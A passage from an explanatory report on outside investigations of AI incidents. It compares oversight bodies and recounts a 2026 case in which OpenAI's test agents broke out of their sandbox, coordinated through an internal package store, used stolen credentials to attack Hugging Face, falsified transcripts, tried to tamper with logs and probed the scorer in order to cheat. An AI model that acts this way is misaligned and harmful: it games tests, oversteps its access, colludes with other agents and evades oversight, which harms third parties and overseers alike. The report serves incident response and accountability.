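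The American board's best-known review examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online, an email service. Hackers whom the board linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior American officials. They had obtained a signing key, which let them forge proof of a user's identity. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

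Microsoft cooperated with the review, but neither the company nor the board could establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft had said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed system's memory. It later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

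This is a success for voluntary review, since outsiders got a large company to publicly correct its account. Even a subpoena might not have solved the central mystery, because Microsoft had said it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the theft.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was examining Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies. The board still had no members in mid-2025, and its status since then is unclear. An administration could halt the board's work with a memo, whereas abolishing the NTSB or the NRC would require an act of Congress.

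### The four models compared

| | NTSB | NRC | Australian government | US Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A transport accident | A risk estimate or a listed event | A serious incident; for intervention, also a company unwilling or unable to respond | A major cyber incident that officials chose for review |
| **Right of entry** | Yes, by statute | Yes, as part of regulating licensed plants | Ministers can authorise access to a company's computers | None |
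| **Speed** | Go-team leaves within two hours | Team starts once the plant is stable and reports in 45 days | 24 hours for consultation, unless the minister skips it | About eight months for the Microsoft review |
| **Protection of evidence** | Controls aircraft wreckage and testing | Quarantines equipment and obtains commitments to preserve data | Can copy data and remove computers | None; relied on what companies had kept |
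| **Publication** | Public reports | Public report after a check for sensitive information | Annual statistics, with case reports to a parliamentary committee | Public report |

An AI developer could agree to much of this by contract, without a statute. The contract could let a named team enter within hours of a listed event, specify which logs the developer must preserve, and let the team's leader decide when to release quarantined machines. It could also set a 45-day deadline and require publication, with cuts only for information that would help an attacker. The parties could follow NTSB practice by keeping lawyers out of the technical work and leaving the conclusions to the outside team.

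But a contract binds only those who sign it. The developer could promise access to its own systems but not to those of a cloud provider or a contractor. It also could not stop a customer from using the report in a lawsuit. Australian law protects companies from civil claims over what they do to comply with an order, and only a legislature can give that protection against all claimants.

A contract is also weaker if the developer changes its mind about letting the team in. The team could sue, but the computers might overwrite the evidence before a court ruled. A large financial penalty for refusing entry would make refusal less likely, though a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might pay it to hide a serious failure.

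### Compulsion and candour

The main argument for compulsory access is that companies are least likely to let investigators in voluntarily when they have the most to hide. OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to law enforcement, and ICS-CERT could not make the instructor with the infected USB drive hand over a list of attendees. Voluntary review can also penalise companies that cooperate. Microsoft answered the board's questions and received a very critical report, while a company that refused could have avoided much of the embarrassment. Requiring every developer to cooperate would remove this incentive to refuse.

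The case against giving investigators these powers is that people become more guarded when they have to answer. A company that expects investigators to seize its records may involve its lawyers earlier, ask staff to write less down, or delay reporting a suspected breach. Employees may answer only what they are asked. This would be especially harmful at an AI developer, where outsiders may not know enough about the software to ask the right questions. The NRC's investigators face a similar problem, because plant employees know the agency can also punish their employer.

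The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of evidence. Investigators can demand a log or a disk image and check whether it is complete, but they can't do that with an engineer's hunch about why a system behaved oddly. The NTSB's rules deal with both by compelling companies to hand over data, inviting their experts to help interpret it, and keeping the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

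In investigations of AI developers, compulsion would be most useful for preserving records and obtaining them from third parties. These tasks depend little on goodwill, and a contract with the developer cannot fully guarantee them. Interviews would probably go better if employees took part voluntarily and had some protection for what they said.

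## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how its AI agents had come to attack another company, Hugging Face. This is the closest publicly known case to an on-site investigation at a frontier AI developer. However, the researchers were there to study the agents' behaviour, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how badly the agents had compromised its systems.

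### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks before the attack, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave notes for one another, and some reached the internet through it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

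The agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The main events after that were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
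| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in the company's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
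| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private datasets.

The two companies identified the source of the intrusion by comparing evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

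OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had understood the earlier warnings. Responders found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize its importance when the tests restarted. An outside team called in on 5 July might have asked what the agents were writing to each other, six days before the agents ran anything on Hugging Face's servers. The outside researchers arrived on 29 July, sixteen days after the intrusion ended, so they could only help explain it.

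OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

### Hugging Face's own investigation

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts. Its staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to help rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours rather than the usual days.

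The team had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. To analyse an attack, an investigator has to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore switched to GLM 5.2 and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

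The researchers at OpenAI had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the cybersecurity filters. An outside response team would need to arrange such an exemption in advance, or it might have to ask for one from the company it is investigating.

Hugging Face also brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that the company recovered from detailed logs the agents had left on a code sandbox. OpenAI had the records of the agents' reasoning.

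### How the researchers came to be invited

Many people wanted more information than OpenAI gave in its first statement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the pressure on the company, whose president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

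On 28 July METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by agents, and independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst cases or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

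METR asked for much more access than it would get the following day. It said investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and interview staff. They should also have complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events. METR wanted them to search the training data for signs of how the behaviour had developed. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested retraining models without parts of that data to see what changed. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

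On 29 July METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, agreed terms with OpenAI for a narrower investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI that evening with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

OpenAI had separate help investigating the breach. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers were checking its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and at Hugging Face. CrowdStrike was therefore closer to a conventional incident response team. OpenAI's later report described CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, whereas METR and Redwood had an agreement to publish.

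### What changed with each visit

OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days. It then invited them back twice because their drafts had identified gaps in the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the joint report, includes a history of the three visits:

| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | A draft without confident conclusions |
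| 5–6 August | The same 1.2 million entries and about 285 transcripts | Approximate times for the agents' actions, and evidence that most relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and a check that the transcripts were nearly complete |

The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit, which left almost no time to study it. Most of its entries were fragments of files. Once the researchers had reassembled them, they had more than 70,000 messages and files.

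They then used the board to test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and had AI analysts search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. If the set was complete, the analysts should have been able to match nearly every message to an agent.

On the second visit, fifteen of the messages in this test concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

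OpenAI had picked the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. For the third visit, it used a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the message board, similar to one the researchers had proposed. The researchers repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the new set included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, though some of those agents' transcripts had gaps.

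This method is useful for any outside investigator who has to rely on a company to select the evidence. It showed that the earlier selection was inadequate, and OpenAI responded by providing more evidence. The method is not fully independent, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and it cannot detect agents that never posted there.

If the researchers had left for good on 31 July, they could not have established how many agents took part. According to the final report, about 1,200 agents were on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity filters. The researchers also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered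 it.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and had inferred that the company might host the solutions. OpenAI's July statement also said the models were after the solutions. But after reading the agents' reasoning, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

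The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If OpenAI had relied on the original explanation, it might have focused on hiding the solutions, which would have done little to discourage agents from investigating the scorer.

### Three people and a very large amount of text

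Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The three researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, and the researchers estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

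The researchers had plenty of computing power but too little time to read the results. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and for three of them they had no time to read and use much of the final analysis. One of the three looked for agents evading security checks, and an incident response team would probably have wanted to read that analysis first.

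The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how the company had put together the data. METR described the researchers as forthcoming. Their help mattered because much of the evidence was hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI's systems worked.

The researchers wrote and revised much of the report away from OpenAI, so they could not always recheck the transcripts. In one footnote, they explain that they could not confirm which agent had ordered the search for Hugging Face credentials because they were off-site when they added that detail. Secure access to the transcripts between visits would have let them check it.

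### The terms

The agreement covered seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their main actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

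The first six questions were similar to ones in METR's July proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which might have helped it shift some of the blame to the test. It turned out to be a good question, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into as instructed, and agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

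The outside researchers could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They were therefore not allowed to follow up an important lead. An OpenAI researcher had told them that the agents' training included collaborating with other agents, which might explain why the agents accepted instructions from the message board. OpenAI's report later confirmed that it had trained the main model for persistence and collaboration.

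The outside investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its planned repairs or the extent of the security breach. They relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack on Hugging Face. None of their seven questions covered what the agents had reached inside OpenAI or whether anything valuable had left the company.

OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. It told the researchers that this period began when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts, however, came from 7 July onwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period examined as 7 to 13 July.

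The end date excluded what may have been the most serious breach of OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and obtained credentials for several internal services. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the company's research infrastructure to the internet. The same day, agents from another unreleased model regained control of Artifactory using material that earlier agents had left behind. This activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack, so an ordinary breach investigation would probably have started with it.

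The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they asked for data and the company decided what to provide. On 3 August they sent a detailed proposal for a broader set of records, but said they could continue without those records if they disclosed the gaps. OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting the records would have taken much longer. It supplied most of them less than two weeks later, after the test on the message board had shown how much was missing.

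The outside investigators could not run the main research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the test under slightly different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour. An isolated copy would have allowed such experiments, though someone would have had to build an environment the model could not escape.

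OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It used this right to withhold some figures and details of how it had trained the main model. The researchers' private report included more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

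According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore learn whether the cuts mattered without learning what was cut, but they have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important.

OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of METR and Redwood's report. The researchers revised it over several rounds of feedback and published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They had not seen OpenAI's report before then, so discrepancies between the two remained. For example, METR and Redwood wrote that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reported 14.

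### Gaps in the evidence

The two reports also do not make clear what happened to the records from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised Artifactory installation. OpenAI assured the researchers that the change had erased all the messages on the earlier board. In its own report, OpenAI said it had taken the old installation offline and "preserved its storage". Both statements could be true if the new installation started empty and OpenAI kept the old disks, in which case the earlier messages may still exist. METR and Redwood saw only one transcript from before the change and no message-board activity between 26 June and 6 July.

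OpenAI copied the new message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then agents had gained control of the cluster that hosted the board and could have changed or deleted messages, a possibility that an earlier copy would have ruled out. The researchers thought this was unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and they saw little reason for agents to do so.

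Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, often because an agent's working environment had reset. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of them. The researchers found only small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out more careful falsification.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them, so the researchers estimated them from points in the transcripts where an agent had seen the current time. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved and found it accurate in most cases.

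At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including some of those coordinating the attack. The attack lost much of its momentum as a result, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The stoppage remains unexplained. The researchers suspected that an outside process had shut the agents down, but did not know what it was. Someone with direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure might have found the answer in its system logs.

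The AI analysts were another weakness. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change.

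GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR and Redwood did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. An investigator could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat some of the work. The developer under investigation would have to let a competitor's model read its agents' private reasoning, or let the investigator run an open-weight model on its premises, as Hugging Face had done on its own premises.

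### How independent was it?

People who discussed the report online generally praised the researchers and criticised OpenAI's terms. They thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and several objected to the exclusion of the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. One argued that an investigation could not be independent if the company being investigated could edit the report and refuse access next time. This critic called for NTSB-level access, and wanted lawmakers to consider requiring it for incidents above a certain severity if companies did not grant it voluntarily.

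Another critic thought the researchers should have withdrawn when they learned that agents had been coordinating before the period they could study in detail. The earlier messages might explain how the behaviour began. The threat to withdraw would have been credible because OpenAI had publicly announced the investigation and would have had to explain its collapse. But withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. By staying, the researchers obtained about a thousand more transcripts and corrected the explanation of the agents' motives.

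METR explained in a footnote why it had accepted the terms. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but stood by its substantive conclusions. It had taken no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits. It called the exercise an excellent precedent.

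This supports part of the critics' case. Concern about future access influenced how the researchers wrote the report, and readers cannot tell which passages it changed. The factual findings are more reliable than the tone, since the researchers explained how they had tested the data and described their own errors in detail. They also risked damage to their professional reputations if OpenAI's report or later evidence contradicted them.

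The limits on the investigation's scope probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions did. The researchers had seen the redacted material and could at least warn readers that it mattered, but they could not do this for records they never requested, since those subjects were off limits.

OpenAI's own report disclosed two embarrassing events that were outside the investigators' scope: the breach of 19 July and the advice in June to let the test continue. OpenAI says CrowdStrike validated key findings. But METR and Redwood could not check OpenAI's explanation of why its staff had missed the warnings, or whether its repairs would prevent another attack.

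## The investigation on site, step by step

METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI after the attack had ended, with seven questions to answer about the agents' behaviour. A team that arrived during a breach would also have to stop it, save the evidence and help the company return to normal. No standard procedure exists for doing this at an AI developer, but general guidance covers most of the steps.

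The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main American guidance on incident response. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), no longer gives detailed instructions because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) is more practical and includes a checklist. CISA wrote it for federal agencies and based it on an older NIST edition, but encouraged private companies to compare their own practices with it, according to The Record's *CISA incident response decision tree for federal agencies*.

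AI developers still need a version of their own. The experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked AI incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. CISA's steps could be adapted to an AI developer as follows:

| Step | What the team needs | What it decides | What it produces | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The first alert, a map of the systems and written permission | Who can order a shutdown, and how responders will communicate | A named leader and a separate chat channel | Discussing the response where the intruder can read it |
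| Scoping | Login records and cloud logs | Which accounts, machines and models to treat as suspect | A list of suspect systems | Stopping at the first compromised account |
| Preservation | Access to the machines and secure storage | What to copy first | Verified copies and a custody record | Restarting a machine before copying its memory |
| Containment | A list of the intruder's ways in | Whether to watch, restrict or cut off the intruder | A coordinated cut-off | Closing one way in and leaving another open |
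| Analysis | The copies, and staff who know what is normal | Which explanation best fits the evidence | A timeline with its gaps marked | Settling on an explanation too early |
| Removal and recovery | Clean software and verified model files | What to rebuild and when to restart | Working systems under close monitoring | Restoring a copy that the intruder has altered |
| Hand-over | The timeline, the evidence and the open questions | Who takes over each task | A report and an index of the evidence | Leaving nobody responsible for unfinished work |

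These steps overlap. CISA expects responders to return to the analysis whenever they find new signs of an intruder.

### An invented case: the first nine hours

The following case is invented. A developer is testing an unreleased model with its own staff and a few outsiders. The model runs on a cluster rented from a cloud provider. A contractor from another company maintains the cluster's monitoring software, and someone has stolen her login credentials.

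At hour 0, the developer receives an alert that the contractor's account has opened a command line on one of the machines serving the model. The login came from an unfamiliar network. CISA advises checking first for an innocent explanation, such as an administrator installing updates. The on-call engineer phones the contractor instead of emailing her, because the intruder may be reading her messages. She has been asleep. Within an hour, the developer declares an incident and calls an outside team it already has a contract with.

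The team is still five hours away, and some of the evidence may be gone before it arrives. In joint advice from five countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) and its partners told victims to collect logs and other evidence first, then act without alerting the intruder, and only then consider hiring outside responders. A visiting team therefore has to work with the choices the company's staff have already made.

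To influence those choices, the team gives its first instructions by phone. The developer should stop the automatic deletion of logs and avoid restarting or rebuilding any machine. It should also limit the cluster's outgoing connections to the few addresses it needs. Limiting connections this way makes it harder to copy large amounts of data out of the cluster, but leaves the machines running with their memory intact. The intruder may notice, though a blocked connection can look like an ordinary network fault.

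One instruction comes too late because the engineer has already restarted a suspicious container, an isolated package in which a program runs. The restart erased whatever the intruder had left inside it.

The team reaches the developer's offices at hour 6. The cluster is in another state, so one member works with the cloud provider to save records there. The first meeting settles who can shut down the model, where the team will store copies, and what it may see. The team uses its own laptops and phones, and one member writes down each decision and the time.

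The team then has to establish what kind of access the intruder had, how far it extended, and what harm it caused. By hour 9, the team has found four earlier sessions in the login records, spread over nine days and involving three machines. On one machine, the intruder could have read a service credential, which programs use to log in to other systems. That credential could open the storage that held the model's weights, which the contractor's account could not.

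Nelson and colleagues warn that an intruder may remain indefinitely on other potential targets if responders do not search them properly. In this case, a team that looked only at the contractor's account would have missed the route to the weights. The responders cancel the service credential immediately, even though the intruder may notice, because copying two terabytes of weights would take only about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and less than half an hour at ten.

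### What each record can prove

The team has to combine several records to establish everything the intruder did, and some disappear much sooner than others. The retention times below are rough, since each company sets its own.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and login records | Which account logged in, when and from where | Who was using the account | Weeks or months |
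| Cloud administration logs | Which account created machines or keys, or changed permissions | What happened inside a machine | Usually months |
| Storage access logs | Which account read or changed a file | Where a copy went next | Months, if the company turned them on |
| Network flow records | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | What the data was | Days to months, if turned on |
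| Processor nodes (the machines that hold the AI chips) and containers | Running programs, open connections and the intruder's tools | Much of what happened before the last restart | Seconds to days |
| Code repositories | What changed, and which account uploaded it | Who wrote the change, since an uploader can fake the author's name and date | Years for the code, often less for the upload records |
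| Training jobs | The code, data and settings used, and the weights saved along the way | Whether someone altered the data before training began | Until someone clears out old files |
| Agent transcripts | An agent's recorded reasoning, commands and results | Whether the transcript is accurate and complete | Some parts vanish when the agent's environment resets |

The team starts with working memory and short-lived containers, because a routine restart can erase both. Temporary disks on rented machines come next, since their contents usually disappear when the customer gives up the machine. Cluster management software may also discard its records quickly. Kubernetes, which many companies use, deletes its record of events after an hour by default. Logs the company has already copied to separate storage can wait.

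When cluster software detects a faulty machine, it may move the work elsewhere and delete the old containers. The responders therefore configure it to stop sending work to the three suspect machines and not to replace them. They then move the machines to a separate network that only the team can reach, but leave them switched on.

A server with eight AI chips may have two terabytes of ordinary memory, which would take more than half an hour to copy at one gigabyte per second. The contents change during copying, so the copy is slightly inconsistent. Standard forensic tools generally miss the separate memory on the AI chips, which may hold the model's weights and the text it is processing. Even ordinary memory can contain passwords and users' text, so the team encrypts every copy.

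For each item of evidence, CISA's checklist requires a note of how the team acquired it, when, and who did so. A sound chain of custody would also include these steps:

- Calculate a hash of each copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Lock the first copy in storage that does not allow changes, and work only on a second copy.
- Record everyone who receives or opens the evidence, and why.
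- Have the cloud provider send its logs directly to storage that the team controls.

A hash can reveal changes made after the team calculated it, but it cannot prove that the original log was genuine. Getting logs directly from the provider reduces the risk of earlier tampering, because the developer's staff and the intruder have less opportunity to alter them.

Nelson and colleagues accept that companies may not follow formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never reach court. A suspected intrusion into a model-serving cluster justifies the extra work, because it could lead to a prosecution or a dispute with the contractor's employer. By hour 13 of the invented case, the team has copied the memory and disks of all three machines and exported the logs.

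### Watching the intruder or cutting off access

Containing the intruder can destroy evidence even if nobody switches off a machine. An intruder who loses access to one account may delete logs or switch to a route the team hasn't found. Responders who wait can learn more about how the intruder got in and what they want, but the intruder may steal more in the meantime.

CISA wants responders to identify as much of the intruder's activity as possible before acting, while weighing the risk of leaving the intruder inside. It allows skilled teams to divert an intruder to a sandbox for observation. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting lawyers first and warn that a deliberate delay may let the intruder gain more access or break into other systems.

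At an AI developer, the decision to cut off an intruder immediately or watch them first should depend mainly on what they can reach. If they can read the weights, the team should close that route at once, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. If they can reach only a few office computers, a day of watching may be worth the risk. A convincing decoy model would be hard to build if the intruder had already used the real one, since they might notice that the decoy gave worse answers.

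The invented team acts in two stages for this reason. It cancels the service credential at hour 9, then spends the next five hours copying memory and looking for other ways in. It finds a login key that the intruder created on the third day. At hour 14, the developer takes ten minutes to end all the contractor's sessions, disable the key and change every password the intruder could have read on the three machines. Changing only the contractor's password might have left the intruder logged in through an existing session.

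At hour 19, someone tries to use the disabled key. The attempt confirms that the intruder is still active and that this route is closed. Other routes may still be open, so the monitoring continues.

Developers can contain some attacks faster if they prepare in advance. Nelson and colleagues suggest that companies consider pre-authorising cloud providers to contain certain attacks automatically. They also suggest considering how long each measure should last. An emergency block might last a few hours, while a better temporary fix could stay in place for two weeks.

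### When to pause serving or training

A developer can restrict a model without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction for models that turn out to be dangerous after release: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer limits most customers' use but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance.

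These options are also useful in a breach, except for destroying the model, which O'Brien and colleagues include as a form of shutdown. Investigators could not examine a destroyed model's files or test its behaviour, so the developer should encrypt and isolate the model instead.

The developer should stop serving a model from any machine that an intruder may control, because the intruder could read users' text or change the model's answers. The developer may be able to move a public service to clean machines, but if the team cannot rule out that someone changed the weights, it should pause the service or return to an older version that it can verify. In the invented case, pausing causes little disruption because the model is unreleased. The testers lose access at hour 14.

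The developer should pause a training run if an intruder could have changed its code, data or saved weights, or if continuing would overwrite evidence. Otherwise, stopping leaves expensive hardware idle for little benefit. In this case, a training run takes its code from a repository that the service credential could read. The team does not yet know whether the credential could also change the code, so the developer saves the current weights and pauses the run at hour 14. By hour 20, the team has confirmed that the credential could only read the code and that nobody else has made suspicious changes, so the run resumes.

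The person who decides whether to pause should not be responsible for finishing the model on time. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue although nobody yet understood why its agents were leaving each other messages. A rule written beforehand could have required them to pause the test until someone understood the messages.

### From analysis to hand-over

The team now builds a timeline, using one time zone and giving the source of each entry. The developer's staff help it separate the contractor's normal work from the intruder's activity. The team also continues to consider more than one explanation. The contractor could have logged in herself and lied about it, or a criminal could have bought her credentials.

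At hour 30, the contractor's employer hands over her laptop with a custody record. The team finds malware on it that copied her credentials two days before the first suspicious login. This makes theft much more likely than an inside job, but does not rule out her involvement.

CISA considers the technical analysis complete when responders have verified the incident, determined its scope, found how the intruder kept access, assessed the effects and formed a hypothesis about what happened. By hour 48, the hypothetical team has met these conditions for everything except the restarted container. More analysis will not recover its contents, so the team records the gap and treats every password that was in the container as stolen.

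Next, the developer removes the intruder's access. CISA warns that intruders often leave several ways back in and may return to parts of the network that the company has already cleaned. The developer therefore rebuilds the three machines together, using software saved before the first login. Before the rebuild, it checks the saved copies for tampering, as Nelson and colleagues advise. It also compares the model files with hashes recorded before the break-in and inspects the scripts that start new containers, because a malicious script could infect every rebuilt machine.

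Nelson and colleagues say that a company may even have to replace the hardware if the attacker was highly sophisticated and responders do not know the full extent of the attack. In the invented example, the team finds no evidence of such an attacker. The testers regain access at hour 66, and the team continues to watch for new logins.

At hour 72 the team hands over a report that separates observations from inferences and states the team's confidence in each conclusion. The report lists two unresolved questions: what the restarted container held, and what was in a 40-gigabyte transfer that left the cluster on the fourth day. It also records any disagreement among the responders and names someone to handle each remaining task.

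The developer must keep both the evidence and the means to read it. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to consider the cost of retaining the necessary hardware and software. For an AI developer, this could include the program that reads its custom logs, the exact version of the model, and the environment the model ran in.

Seventy-two hours would rarely be enough to finish a serious case. Nelson and colleagues say that recovery now often takes weeks or months. For a federal agency, CISA reviews the completed checklist and can require more work before closing the case. A private developer can usually decide that the incident is over, unless its contract gives the outside team a role in that decision.

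### When the suspect is an AI agent

If the unfamiliar logins came from the developer's own agents, the team would still have to stop the activity and save the evidence, but it would have much less reason to watch the activity first. The developer already has the agents' transcripts and can later test an isolated copy of the model. The copy may behave differently, but letting the original agents continue could harm other companies.

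Agents can also work quickly. According to METR, the agents at OpenAI found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours and later tried to tamper with logs.

Responders should first cut off network access for every agent that may be involved and prevent new ones from starting, because stopping agents one at a time may give the others time to react. They should then save the agents' working environments and any shared storage before ending the runs. They must also look for passwords, files and instructions that later agents could use. For each run, they should record the model version, original instructions, available tools and settings. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so responders would need to repeat a test many times to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

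Transcripts need checking because agents may alter them, as some did at OpenAI. A transcript can still be very good evidence if other records support it, and investigators can use it without believing every entry. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* discusses the problem of altered transcripts under the heading "The transcript is not evidence", which goes too far.

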